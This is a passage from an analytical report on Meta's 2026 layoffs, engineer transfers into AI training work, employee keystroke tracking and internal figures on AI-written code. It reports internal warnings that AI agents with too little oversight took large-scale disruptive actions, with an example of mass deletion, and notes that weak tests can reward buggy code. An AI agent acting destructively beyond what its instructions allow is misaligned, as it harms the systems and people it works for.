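In the April memo, Gale said the layoffs would make Meta more efficient and help offset its "other investments". Zuckerberg was more explicit at a town hall on 30 April, the first time he had spoken to employees directly about the layoffs. He said Meta had two major costs, computing infrastructure and people, and spending more on one left less for the other. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blames layoffs on capital spending* (Paul, 2026) reports that he also said the cuts were unrelated to the "AI native" reorganisation and to Meta's work on agents.

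That separation is hard to accept because the Project OT documents placed the May layoffs and the redesign of teams in a single plan, and Gale announced further details of both in one memo on 18 May. According to Bloomberg, she wrote that the new structure would make Meta "more productive". Zuckerberg may have meant only that agents had not yet made these 8,000 people unnecessary, which would fit his later comments about agents.

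The cost argument has some merit. Assuming each employee costs $500,000 a year, the 8,000 layoffs in May would save $4 billion a year. That is small compared with Meta's capital expenditure, but large compared with its expected free cash flow for 2026. Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) cites an expected 83% fall in free cash flow that year, which would reduce it from roughly $44 billion in 2025 to about $7 billion.

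However, very little of the saving could come before 2027. Halverson and Boyanton of The Seattle Times reported that the official leaving date in Washington state was 22 July. Someone with five years' service who left that day would receive 26 weeks' base pay, but only 23 weeks of the year were left. On base pay alone, Meta would spend slightly more on that person in 2026 than if it had kept them.

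Zuckerberg wrote less about costs in the memo he sent on the day of the layoffs. He told employees that "success isn't a given" in AI and that the leading companies would define the next generation. *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this detached tone with his tone in 2022, when he announced 11,000 layoffs to correct his own overhiring and said he had got things wrong. This time he presented the layoffs as part of a strategy.

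### 18 to 20 May

In a memo on Monday 18 May, Gale said that Meta would move 7,000 employees to AI work and remove managerial roles. Together with the layoffs, these changes affected about one in five employees. Reuters reported that some employees had already been transferred and that others would hear about their transfers on Wednesday. Transfers to Applied AI, the new engineering division, were compulsory, but Meta said that anyone who joined would be safe from the layoffs. In New York, hundreds of employees planned to meet for drinks on Tuesday to "commiserate or celebrate, pick your poison", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026).

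According to TechSpot, Zuckerberg met senior executives on Tuesday 19 May and halted planning for the November wave. Meta has since confirmed that its leaders dropped that wave, but the timing comes from one internal document that Paul reviewed.

Most accounts place the decision hours before the first wave of layoffs, but that is probably true only for some countries. Meta sent the first layoff emails in Singapore at 4 a.m. on Wednesday, which was 1 p.m. on Tuesday, May 19, in California. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* puts the decision on "the night of May 19". If that means night in California, Meta had already begun laying people off, and Zuckerberg could still have stopped the American layoffs but not the whole first wave.

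About 8,000 people lost their jobs. The same day, Zuckerberg told the remaining employees that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" and admitted that Meta had not communicated clearly enough. Employees replied by quoting the words "company-wide" and "expect" back at him. One wrote, "Things sometimes go 'unexpectedly'" (Paul, 2026, *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs*). As they recognized, his statement did not rule out cuts in individual teams or layoffs of any kind in 2027. In August, Engadget wrote that Meta had abandoned the second wave "or at least paused" it.

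### Which roles Meta cut

The best evidence comes from a notice Meta had to file in Washington state, which lists 1,395 job cuts on teams that include Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, advertising and infrastructure. GeekWire puts this at about 20% of Meta's roughly 7,000 employees in the Seattle region, twice the rate for the whole company. The region had about 9% of Meta's workforce but about 17% of the layoffs.

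Halverson and Boyanton report that engineers and product managers were hit hardest. Downtown Bellevue's *Meta Cuts 699 Bellevue Jobs Amid Wider Washington Layoffs* says software engineers made up about a third of the total. FOX Business' *Meta lays off nearly 1,400 Washington employees in latest tech workforce cut* also mentions data scientists, content designers and IT staff. These figures don't show whether Meta singled out engineers, because nobody has published what share of its Washington staff were engineers before the cuts. The losses among product managers fit the pod model, in which "builders" share the product manager's job, but they could equally reflect ordinary cost-cutting.

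Orosz estimates that about 10% of engineers across the company lost their jobs, the same rate as for all staff. Infrastructure and product teams lost another 20–30% of their engineers to AI training work. Such a team with 20 engineers would therefore have lost two to layoffs and four to six to transfers.

### Why Zuckerberg changed his mind

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg dropped the second wave. Paul's August investigation found that by 19 May employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that agents were falling short, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its AI spending. Other outlets presented these pressures as causes. The Next Web wrote that Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not deliver, while Politis attributed the decision to both the technology's shortcomings and the backlash.

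Much of the evidence in these accounts dates from after the decision. The table separates what Meta's leaders could have known on 19 May from what came later or has no clear date.

| Explanation | Known by 19 May | Later, or without a clear date |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' revolt | Elephant pictures, flyers in the offices, and a petition with more than 1,000 signatures against software that tracked employees' computer use | The fall in Meta's Pulse survey of employee sentiment |
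| Weak results from agents | Internal warnings about reliability in March and about disruptive agents in April | Bosworth's June post comparing code changes with new features; the Instagram break-ins in June |
| Investors' doubts | Worries in April that AI spending would eat into profits | The fall in free cash flow to $0.8 billion in the second quarter, which Meta reported in July |

People who argue that the agents were weak usually cite Bosworth's June figures, which showed code changes up 220% in a year but new or upgraded features up only 36%. Zuckerberg cannot have read that post in May, but he may have seen earlier versions of the data, since companies normally collect such figures for months before an executive posts them. Paul's statement that internal data already suggested the agents were weak by 19 May supports that possibility, but none of the published productivity figures has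 an earlier date. The warnings from March and April existed by May, but they were more about the damage agents could do than about how much useful work agents were producing.

The agents' disappointing results also don't explain why Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave that night. They would explain why it had become less attractive, and they were a good reason to delay the decision. But the cuts were planned for November, more than five months away, and executives had expected to adjust them as AI developed, so they could have kept planning and decided in October.

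The revolt better explains why Zuckerberg dropped the planning when he did. Meta was about to dismiss 8,000 people, and the remaining employees would immediately ask whether they were next. He could not honestly tell them that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 while his executives were preparing some for November. He dropped the planning on Tuesday and gave employees that assurance on Wednesday.

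Employees had already been angry for weeks when, on 30 April, Zuckerberg refused to rule out more cuts. Gale refused too, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*. If pressure from employees changed his mind, it probably did so in the 19 days after that meeting. The protest grew in May. Mack Ward, a software engineer, urged colleagues to sign the petition in a post that more than 2,000 of them liked. In the week before the layoffs, Bosworth said at a question-and-answer session that many employees were anxious about their futures and added, "It's all bad", according to a recording described in The Philadelphia Inquirer. But Meta's leaders did not give way on everything. They kept the tracking software running until June and did not make the transfers voluntary.

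Investors' doubts are the least convincing explanation. Shareholders who worry about spending usually welcome layoffs, and Axios described the April announcement as a sign of companies cutting jobs to reassure them. Human Resources Director's *Meta rumoured to be cutting 20% of workforce* noted that Meta's shares rose on the first report in March. Zuckerberg gave up savings that these investors would probably have liked when he cancelled the November cuts. Their doubts could have pushed him towards cancelling only by persuading him that agents could not support smaller teams, in which case the agents' limitations would be the real cause.

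Good business results may have made the savings less urgent. First-quarter revenue rose 33% from a year earlier, Meta's largest such increase in five years. But Meta had already reported those results when Zuckerberg, at the April town hall, did not rule out more layoffs.

The transfers may also have contributed to the cancellation. By the end of May, some engineering units had already shrunk by as much as 30%, and their leaders didn't yet know whether they could cope, so planning another cut to the same teams would have meant guessing. No source reports that anyone made this argument to Zuckerberg.

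The most plausible account is that doubts about agents made the second wave less valuable to Meta, and that Zuckerberg dropped it when he did because he needed to reassure the people who kept their jobs in the first wave. This is an inference from dates, and a single document from the meeting could disprove it.

### What Zuckerberg said in June and July

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in a memo on Friday 12 June, according to The News International's *Mark Zuckerberg addresses more Meta layoff concerns after admitting ‘mistakes’* (2026), which credits Reuters. "We've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more," he wrote. He repeated that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 and said he wanted to give employees as much stability as possible. But he did not want to "overpromise", he warned, because the world was changing in ways Meta could not control.

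Zuckerberg was most specific about management. Applied AI had up to 50 non-managers for each manager. Paul and Babu report in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mistakes' in AI Workforce Shift* that Meta would now scale back how many people each manager oversees. It would also spend more on team events and hold a large hackathon in July.

In the memo, Zuckerberg gave his clearest defence of how Meta had carried out the restructuring. He argued that creating new roles let Meta shrink teams knowing that it could "transfer some people back" if it had cut too far, a passage quoted in IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*. This is a reasonable way to limit the risk of a forecast about AI, and Meta did later let some engineers return to their old teams. But it worked only for the 7,000 people who had moved. To recover the knowledge of the 8,000 it had laid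 off, Meta would have had to rehire them.

At a town hall on 2 July, Zuckerberg said the development of agents had not "really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. He also conceded that the job cuts had been less "clean" than intended, according to Dunham (2026), in *'He'd already lost before he started'*. The slow period he described had begun by early March, about 11 weeks before he cancelled the second wave on 19 May. That makes it more likely that agents had disappointed him by then, although he was speaking with hindsight and did not link the slow progress to the cancellation.

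Zuckerberg still expected the benefits of agents to arrive within three to six months, The Next Web reports. Counting from the July town hall, that meant between early October 2026 and early January 2027. The second wave of layoffs, originally planned for November, would have fallen in that period. His forecast doesn't suggest that he had given up on the idea behind Project OT. By his own account, he had been wrong about the speed, and he thought he was off by a matter of months.

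### Good judgement or a reckless plan

SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026) credits Zuckerberg for the reversal, arguing that he made the right decision on the evidence, against the momentum of a large organisation and after championing the idea himself. Chief executives often continue their own projects after the signs turn bad, so the point deserves some weight. But the article relies heavily on the figures that Bosworth posted in June, and it treats the Reuters investigation as explaining a decision that Reuters could not explain. Cancelling could have been wise whatever Zuckerberg's reasons were, but calling it a response to evidence requires knowing what evidence he had.

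Orosz thinks Meta should never have needed to reverse course, and he accuses its leaders of acting irrationally and irresponsibly. He also believes they ignored the risk that, if one of the largest American technology employers dismissed so many people because of AI, governments might strengthen protections against such layoffs or tax AI. That risk is speculative, but Meta had reason to consider it because it was already fighting court cases over harm to children.

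Stacey Harris of Sapient Insights, a firm that studies human-resources technology, told Dunham that Zuckerberg had forgotten how much agents need context, human interaction and auditing. In her firm's survey, 36% of organisations used AI in some way in their human-resources or workforce processes. About 15% of those had adopted it too early, and their business results had fallen considerably. She said they had lacked efficient processes, so they "just sped up really bad processes". Software engineering at Meta is very different from payroll and recruitment at an average company, so her percentages are weak evidence about it. Her point about auditing applies more directly, because Meta's staff warned in April about agents acting without enough oversight.

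Readers can agree with both Orosz and SmarterArticles, because Orosz is judging the January plan and SmarterArticles is judging its cancellation in May. The first wave is harder to defend on either view. If Zuckerberg knew by 19 May that agents were not ready to replace people, he also had reason to reconsider the 8,000 layoffs that Meta was about to complete. He could answer, as he had told employees in April, that those layoffs were paying for data centres and did not depend on agents. That answer is weaker for the teams that lost another fifth or more of their engineers to transfers in the same month as the layoffs, because they needed some way to do the same work with far fewer people.

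Stopping the second wave was also much easier than stopping the first would have been. Meta had not decided how many people to lay off in November, had not told anyone they were losing their job, and had paid no severance. It could resume planning whenever its leaders thought the agents were ready.

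## Engineers moved to produce training data, and the recording of keystrokes

Meta needed data to train AI agents to take over more work, and in 2026 it turned to its own employees to get it. It moved thousands of engineers and other staff to AI work, many of them to write problems for AI models to solve. It also installed software on employees' computers in the United States to record their activity. According to Politis, Meta later told Reuters that Project OT included moving staff to priority areas such as producing training data.

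### Why Meta wanted its employees' work

An AI model that operates a computer typically receives a goal and a picture of the screen, then chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing a word. Developers can train it to imitate people by recording them at work, matching each screen to what the person did next, and adjusting the model until it predicts those actions. A recording might show someone filing an expense claim open a list of categories, scroll down and choose "travel". The web has vast amounts of text and code, but far fewer recordings like this.

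Meta gave employees much the same explanation in April. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement that AI models were already very good at coding but lacked basic skills such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Bosworth, the chief technology officer, also wanted to record corrections, writing that agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene", according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A correction is useful because it shows the agent's mistake and what a person did instead.

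Coding models can also learn without copying anyone. Developers give the model a problem and automatic tests. The model makes several attempts, a program tests each one, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can reuse a good problem many times.

The problem has to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but easy enough that it sometimes succeeds. In a common version of this method, the model learns from the differences between its attempts. If a share *p* of them pass, the variance of the pass-or-fail scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when half the attempts pass and zero when they all pass or all fail. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If all eight fail, it learns nothing from comparing them. Meta's exact method may differ, but any company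 training models this way needs a steady supply of new problems, because the old ones become too easy. It also needs people who can write reliable tests, because if a test misses a bug, training rewards the model for writing code with that bug.

AI companies often pay contractors to produce training data. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, co-founded Scale AI, one of the largest companies in that business. Zuckerberg said in a recording of an internal meeting in April that the average Meta employee had "significantly higher" intelligence than those contractors, and that he would rather enlist top employees. Business Insider's *Inside Meta’s Effort to Draft 7,000 Workers Into Its AI Task Force* (2026) reports that he expected this to be a big advantage but called it a "hypothesis" for now.

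### Applied AI and "the draft"

Meta created the Applied AI division in March 2026. Its head, Maher Saba, was a vice-president in Reality Labs and had long worked under Bosworth. The division's job was to make Meta's models better at coding and to use those models to create agents that could do most of the work of building, testing and releasing Meta's future products.

Saba started with top software engineers from across the company. In April he announced in a memo that Meta was moving them into the division and would start telling them that week. Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026) describes the transfers as part of a reorganisation to prepare for layoffs.

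Many more people found out on 20 May, in an email saying that Meta had picked them for AI work because of their "strong performance" and technical ability. About 8,000 other employees received layoff notices the same day. According to The State of AI, those picked could either join the unit or leave the company. Employees called the transfers "the draft". Four of them described reactions to Business Insider that ranged from relief to dread, and some people asked on Blind, an anonymous workplace app, what Applied AI did. Bosworth called the reorganisation "atrocious", according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026).

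If the emails accurately described how Meta chose people, the transfers worked against another part of Project OT by taking some of Meta's strongest engineers from the teams it wanted to shrink.

The clearest accounts of the work come from three employees who spoke anonymously to WIRED (2026). One said the tasks included writing puzzles to test how reliably models from Meta and other companies could solve them, and found this easier than their previous software development, but menial. Another described a set of tasks every week and very little contact with other people. These three may not be representative of the thousands of employees involved, but TechSpot also reports that staff criticised the work as repetitive in internal posts.

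There is less evidence that engineers spent much of their time judging models' answers. In May, two employees told Business Insider that they expected to do data labelling, such as tagging images or correcting chatbot responses, but this was a prediction. Testing a puzzle on several models involves checking their answers, though automatic tests can do much of that. Comparing its models with other companies' may also have shown Meta where it was behind. If a rival's model solves a puzzle and Meta's doesn't, the puzzle is difficult but not impossible for current AI.

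Engineers who kept their old jobs could also produce training data. Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta asked thousands of them to use its own coding agent, MetaCode, in their daily work to improve its models' coding. Reuters had reported in April that Meta was pressing staff to use agents even when this slowed them down in the short term. Accepting that slowdown makes more sense if Meta also wanted the data for training.

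Meta says that data from Applied AI helped train a model it released in July. This was probably Muse Spark 1.1, which came out on 9 July. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* claims major improvements in coding and in using computers and other tools. Meta also launched an image model that week, but software puzzles would have been much less useful for training it. None of this settles Zuckerberg's hypothesis, because there seems to be no public comparison of puzzles written by Meta's engineers with puzzles written by contractors.

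At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, a division of 6,500 people costs $3.25 billion a year, not much less than the $4 billion that the May layoffs would save on the same assumption. Little of this was new spending, because Meta was already paying most of these people. Meta mainly gave up the work they would otherwise have done on its products and infrastructure.

### Why some reports give 6,500 and others 7,000

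Meta moved about 7,000 people to AI work in several groups, and Applied AI alone had about 6,500 engineers and product managers in June, according to WIRED.

HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs* lists the four destinations named in Gale's memo of 18 May: Applied AI, the Agent Transformation Accelerator, Central Analytics and Enterprise Solutions. Central Analytics would measure productivity and provide analytics for developing agents. Gale promised details of Enterprise Solutions later.

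Some later reports blur this distinction. Tronco writes that Meta moved roughly 7,000 employees to Applied AI, which conflicts with the memo. The State of AI says Meta moved 6,500 people to the division, but WIRED's figure is the division's total size, which would include anyone Meta hired or assigned there in other ways.

It is unclear whether the 7,000 includes the engineers who had been moving to Applied AI since April, so the difference of 500 between the two figures may not be the number of people who went to the other three groups. Meta had not disclosed how it divided the 7,000 among the groups when The Next Web's *Meta moves 7,000 people into AI roles* appeared in May.

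### What the tracking software recorded

Meta called its recording programme the Model Capability Initiative. A research scientist announced it on 21 April in an internal channel for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that builds the company's models. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. IBTimes UK, citing CNBC, reported that the sites included Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia.

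For imitation training, the clicks and keystrokes supply the actions, and the snapshots show what the person was looking at. If the snapshots were only occasional, many actions would have had no matching snapshot. The recordings also wouldn't show what someone was trying to do. Someone who opens and closes three menus may be following a procedure or lost. Meta would have had to work out people's goals from other information, or use only the clearest parts of the recordings.

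Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance. In July, employees suing Meta over the layoffs alleged that it had used activity-monitoring data to choose whom to dismiss. Stone also said safeguards protected "sensitive content", but he did not explain which kinds of data they excluded. Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents.

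The programme covered only employees based in the United States. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in general terms.

European law is much stricter. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, said this kind of monitoring would likely violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. Italy bans electronic monitoring of employees' productivity, though Meta could have argued that it was training models and not measuring productivity. These laws may explain why Meta left European staff out, but the published reports don't give its reason.

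### Opt-outs, exposed data and the pause

At first, employees in the programme could not opt out. More than 1,800 people eventually signed a petition against the programme. In early June, Meta told employees in an internal memo seen by the BBC that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). According to HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026), the exemptions were limited and meant for staff who handled sensitive work. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

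Employees can pause the recording before opening a private document, but if a colleague's confidential message appears unexpectedly, the software may take a snapshot before they can react. Opponents of the programme within the company said the change was not enough and demanded that Meta end the programme.

Less than three weeks later, Meta paused the recording because an engineer had found that people across the company could see data from the programme, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the pause on 22 June, about two months after Meta announced the programme. *Meta pauses employee activity monitoring after 'high-priority security' incident* (The News International, 2026) also attributes the pause to concerns about data security.

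The exposure undermined Meta's assurances because colleagues could have read the data even if Meta had kept its promise to use it only for training. Filters that remove passwords would not have solved this, because private conversations contain plenty of sensitive material that such filters would not flag. Employees had worried mostly about what the software would capture and how Meta would use it.

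The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Business Standard reported on 15 September that Meta had not permanently cancelled it and had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. This was a larger concession than the June pauses, because employees would no longer need Meta's permission to stay out. Meta had not explained how it had used the data already collected, or whether it had trained any models on it.

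### The offer to leave Applied AI

Meta also retreated on the transfers. About six weeks after the May draft, it told the reassigned staff in a memo that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to help with the AI training work. Business Insider first reported the memo, according to The State of AI, and a Meta spokesperson said the new policy gave employees more flexibility.

Reports differ on where people could go. TechSpot reports that Meta allowed some employees to return to their former teams, while Tronco writes that some could look for other opportunities within the company. An engineer whose old team had closed the post or changed its work would have had to find another job inside Meta. No published figure shows how many people asked to leave Applied AI, or how many succeeded.

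The division continued without a public end date. In September Meta was asking some of the division's engineers whether they wanted to become managers, so the division was evidently still large enough to need more managers. No published report suggests that Meta has withdrawn the offer to leave.

### Were employees training their replacements?

Many employees believed Meta was using their work to build the systems that would replace them. But Stone said Meta was building agents "to help people complete everyday tasks using computers" and needed real examples.

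Bosworth's April memo was closer to the employees' view. He wanted agents to "primarily do the work", which would leave people to supervise them, but he did not say how many people that would take. Reuters also says that Applied AI and the Agent Transformation Accelerator aimed to build agents for tasks that staff were then doing.

The Project OT documents connect the tracking software to staffing. According to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, one planning document covered both agents and smaller teams. Executives had been developing this plan since January, three months before Meta announced the software. When employees objected in April, they had to guess how better agents would affect the size of their teams, while their leaders were already working through scenarios for cutting some teams by 60%. Meta also described Project OT as an exercise in both cutting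 costs and producing training data.

Meta still has a reasonable defence. The skills in the April announcement were very general, and an agent that can use a dropdown menu is as useful for booking a holiday as for automating an accounts department. Meta was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and would have wanted better training data even if it had planned no layoffs. No published document shows that Meta intended to record a particular team in order to automate that team's jobs.

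An agent that halves the time a task takes can help an employee or replace one, depending on whether the employer keeps the team the same size. Stone's statement about helping people could therefore be true and the employees' fear still justified. Project OT shows that Meta was seriously considering smaller teams, but Zuckerberg dropped the second wave before outsiders could see how far it would go.

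There is no public evidence that Meta has used the recordings to replace anyone. It collected them for only about two months and has not said whether it used them. The charge is stronger for the engineers in Applied AI, because Meta says it used the division's data to train a model it released. That model may have been Muse Spark 1.1, whose main improvements included coding, the work many of those engineers had done before the draft.

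## What Meta's own data showed about AI-written code

While Applied AI worked on better coding models, engineers across Meta were already using agents, and some employees posted figures about the results on the company's internal network. Reuters obtained several of these posts, which are the best public evidence on whether agents were doing enough useful work for teams to shrink. Meta declined to comment on the posts.

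### The figures and the early warnings

Bosworth posted the best-known comparison in early June 2026. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists all four figures from Meta's internal posts and where each came from.

| What Meta counted | Change from a year earlier | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | Bosworth's post, early June |
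| Changes that reached users as new or upgraded features | +36% | Bosworth's post, early June |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | Internal posts, date and author unknown |
| Time employees spent resolving those incidents | +70% | Internal posts, date and author unknown |

Major incidents included service disruptions and possible data leaks, according to The Next Web. Tina writes that the time spent on them rose by as much as 70%, while the other accounts put the increase at 70%.

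Months earlier, in March, infrastructure teams had reported "reliability warning signs" that they linked to the growing amount of AI-generated code. In April, another internal post, quoted by TechSpot, warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

The April post was about what agents do with their access to Meta's systems, a separate problem from bugs in the code they write. For example, an employee who has to free up storage might delete a few old folders and ask a colleague about the rest, while an agent with the same access could delete thousands in minutes if its instructions didn't rule that out. The published excerpts don't describe any real case, so it is unclear what the agents at Meta did or how much damage followed. Tina presents the agents' actions as the cause of the 40% rise in incidents, but TechSpot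 reports the warning and the rise separately.

### Working out the ratios

Code changes rose by 220%, to 3.2 times their old level. For example, a company might have made 1,000 code changes in the earlier period, 100 of them visible to users, and spent 100 hours on ten major incidents. At Meta's growth rates, it would now make 3,200 changes, 136 of them visible to users, and spend 170 hours on 14 incidents.

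| Ratio | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 1,000 code changes | 10 | 4.4 | −56% |
| Incidents per 100 user-facing changes | 10 | 10.3 | +3% |
| Hours per incident | 10 | 12.1 | +21% |
| Incident hours per user-facing change | 1 | 1.25 | +25% |

Incidents became much rarer relative to the amount of code but stayed about as common relative to what users received, and each one took longer to fix. The 220% and 36% figures, which SmarterArticles calls the only two anyone needs, can't show whether the extra code did any harm. The incident figures suggest that it did some, though far less than the growth in code would imply if every change carried the same risk.

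The staffing cut implied by these ratios depends heavily on how output is measured. If agents caused all the growth and the number of employees stayed the same, Meta could have produced the previous year's code changes with 31% of its people, a cut of 69%. Under the same assumptions, it would have needed 74% of them to produce the previous year's user-facing changes, a cut of 26%. The 60% cut in the scenarios is smaller than the first figure but more than double the second. No published document shows that the planners used either measure.

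A 26% cut would leave a team of ten with about seven people, which is within the five to eight recommended by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. LeadDev recommends shrinking teams as the last step. It also presents the 220% as an early result of Meta's pods, but Bosworth's figure was not limited to teams that had adopted them.

### Why these ratios are only illustrative

Bosworth's two figures cover different software. The 220% refers to internal platforms and infrastructure, while the 36% refers to features that reached Meta's users. Cornelißen writes that the rest of the code got stuck in between, which treats the two figures as the start and end of a single process. If the two figures measure separate work, the agents may have added far more to Meta's internal tools than to Instagram or WhatsApp. Better internal tools can be worth having even if users never see them.

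Reports also differ on what the 36% measures. TechSpot describes it as the number of features, and The Next Web as the number of changes that reached users as features. One large feature can take hundreds of changes, so the two numbers could grow at very different rates.

The incident figures also have problems. On an engineering podcast in April, Meta (2026) said its internal term for an incident covers everything from a complete outage to a planned event, such as a large migration, that might affect other services. The 40% refers only to major incidents, which should exclude most of the routine cases, but the count could still rise if teams changed how they classified incidents, even if nothing more went wrong. The podcast's host added that when a major site goes down, the cause is often a change to its configuration, the settings that control how the software runs. If agents caused incidents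 by altering settings or deleting data, it would make little sense to divide those incidents by the number of code changes.

Code changes also differ in risk. Meta has a system that scores the risk of each one, and has used the scores to let engineers release low-risk changes in periods such as the holiday shopping season, when some teams used to stop releasing code. Adding many low-risk changes would reduce the average number of incidents per change even if risky changes became more likely to cause incidents. Suppose that 500 of the imaginary company's original 1,000 changes were risky and caused all ten incidents, a rate of 2%. If 600 of the later 3,200 changes were risky and caused all 14 incidents, the rate for risky changes would have risen to 2.3%, while the overall rate fell from 1% to 0.4%.

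The layoffs and transfers, which affected about a fifth of Meta's employees, also distort Bosworth's figures, but how much depends on the period he used. If he compared the latest 12 months with the 12 before, the layoffs of 20 May affected only the last few weeks. If he compared a few weeks in spring 2026 with the same weeks in 2025, the effect could be large. A team that lost 30% of its engineers and still shipped 36% more would have shipped 94% more per engineer, which would be an impressive result for the agents.

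Orosz blames the reorganisation for what he calls a string of embarrassing outages. He argues that until around April, Meta had a strong engineering culture built on moving fast with stable infrastructure. His explanation fits the later incidents well, but infrastructure teams gave their first warning in March, before most of the transfers and all of the May layoffs. The Instagram takeovers, the period's best-known security failure, don't settle the matter either. *The Instagram Breach Is Documented. 'AI Wrote the Code' Is Not* (Owen, 2026) found no public record that AI had written the faulty code.

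Both explanations could account for the longer time per incident. Engineers who understood the systems had left, and those who stayed may have been searching for faults in code that no person had written. Meta could separate the two by looking only at teams that kept all their engineers. If those teams' incidents also took about 21% longer to resolve, the loss of staff could not be the main reason.

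### How much more code can lead to few more features

Besides writing the code for a feature, someone must decide what to build, agree on it with other teams, and review, test and release the code. Agents that speed up the coding don't by themselves speed up these other steps.

If coding takes a share *c* of the total work and becomes 3.2 times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/3.2). With *c* at 38.5%, the result is 1.36, which matches the 36% rise in Meta's user-facing changes. At that share, output would rise by only 63% even if coding took no time. Meta hasn't published the real share, and more code is not the same as faster coding, but the example shows that a gap like Bosworth's can appear even when agents write good code.

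This explains why features grew slowly, but not what the rest of the code was for. Much of it may have been maintenance. Even before Project OT, engineers at Meta made more than 14% of their code changes explicitly to improve existing code. In his talk about Reality Labs, Thomas said he wanted to spend less time on routine work such as updating tests, fixing things that had broken and reviewing mundane code changes. Agents are well suited to much of this work because the goal is clear and a computer can often check the result.

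Suppose 20 of every 100 code changes used to reach users. After growth at Meta's rates, 27 of 320 would, and the number that didn't would have grown from 80 to 293. Some of those would be useful repairs and tests, and some would be abandoned experiments or code nobody needed. Tina concludes that most of the AI's code was noise, but the figures alone can't show how much of it was.

Review is harder to expand than coding. If engineers spent the same total time reviewing 3.2 times as many changes, each change would get 31% as much time. They could review less carefully and miss more mistakes, keep their standards and let unreviewed changes pile up, or spend more time on review and less on new features. In Cornelißen's view, when AI writes the code, the work moves into review, checking and incident response, which a count of code changes doesn't measure.

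Testing has run into a similar limit. Traditional testing "can't keep pace" with the constant changes to hundreds of millions of lines of code at Meta, according to Thummala, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Bugs Before They Land*. They describe a system in which AI models write new tests for each code change before it goes live. The tests are meant to fail if the change has introduced a bug, and the system creates them in two ways:

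- It works out what the change is supposed to do and what might go wrong, then writes tests for the likely failures.
- It assumes that the change is a bug, whatever its purpose, and writes tests that expose any difference between the old and new behaviour.

The second method can catch bugs that nobody thought to look for, but it also produces false alarms. If an engineer changes the order of comments on a page, a test based on the old order will fail even though the change is intentional. Meta therefore uses fixed rules and a panel of AI models to identify which failures probably reveal real bugs, and people check some of the results. The system is now in production, and Thummala and colleagues report that it helps engineers catch more bugs with less work. By October, Meta was using AI to relieve a bottleneck that AI-written code had made worse, though better tests don't help anyone decide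 which features are worth building.

Coordination may also have become harder. In a keynote on developer productivity, Patel and Hirano (2024) said Meta's data scientists had identified technical managers, project management, review time and uninterrupted time to focus among the influences on how many code changes its developers made. Faster tools for building and automatically checking software made too little difference at Meta's scale. Project OT gave everyone faster tools but removed many of the people who did this management. The keynote predates agents that can carry out a whole coding task, so the relative importance of these factors may have changed, but product teams still had to agree on what to build.

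### Targets and token rankings

Patel and Hirano also warned against using the number of code changes as a target. They said it could reveal broader trends but was "not generally useful for teams to goal on". With such a target, people may start to produce whatever the company counts. An engineer could triple the count by splitting one piece of work into three small changes, without adding anything for users.

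By 2026 Meta was rewarding the use of AI itself. It set targets for AI use, and rankings compared employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. A token ranking rewards heavy use whether or not the work succeeds. An agent that fails nine times before it finds the answer uses far more tokens than one that gets it right the first time. Employees can also rise in the ranking by giving agents unnecessary tasks or leaving them running longer than the work requires.

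A target for AI use can be sensible because people often need practice before a new tool saves them time, and a target can get reluctant employees past that stage. It becomes harmful if managers keep treating heavy use as proof of good work. Owen, who checked a talk Orosz gave in June, thought its account of incentives was the part most worth acting on. It is unknown how much of the 220% came from such incentives.

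Cornelißen recommends that companies count what reaches users as well as what developers produce, and include the time spent on incidents. Bosworth's post did the first, so by June Meta's leaders were not relying on code volume alone. Cornelißen also credits the data with stopping the second wave of layoffs, but Bosworth's post came too late to have stopped it.

### The gap in other companies

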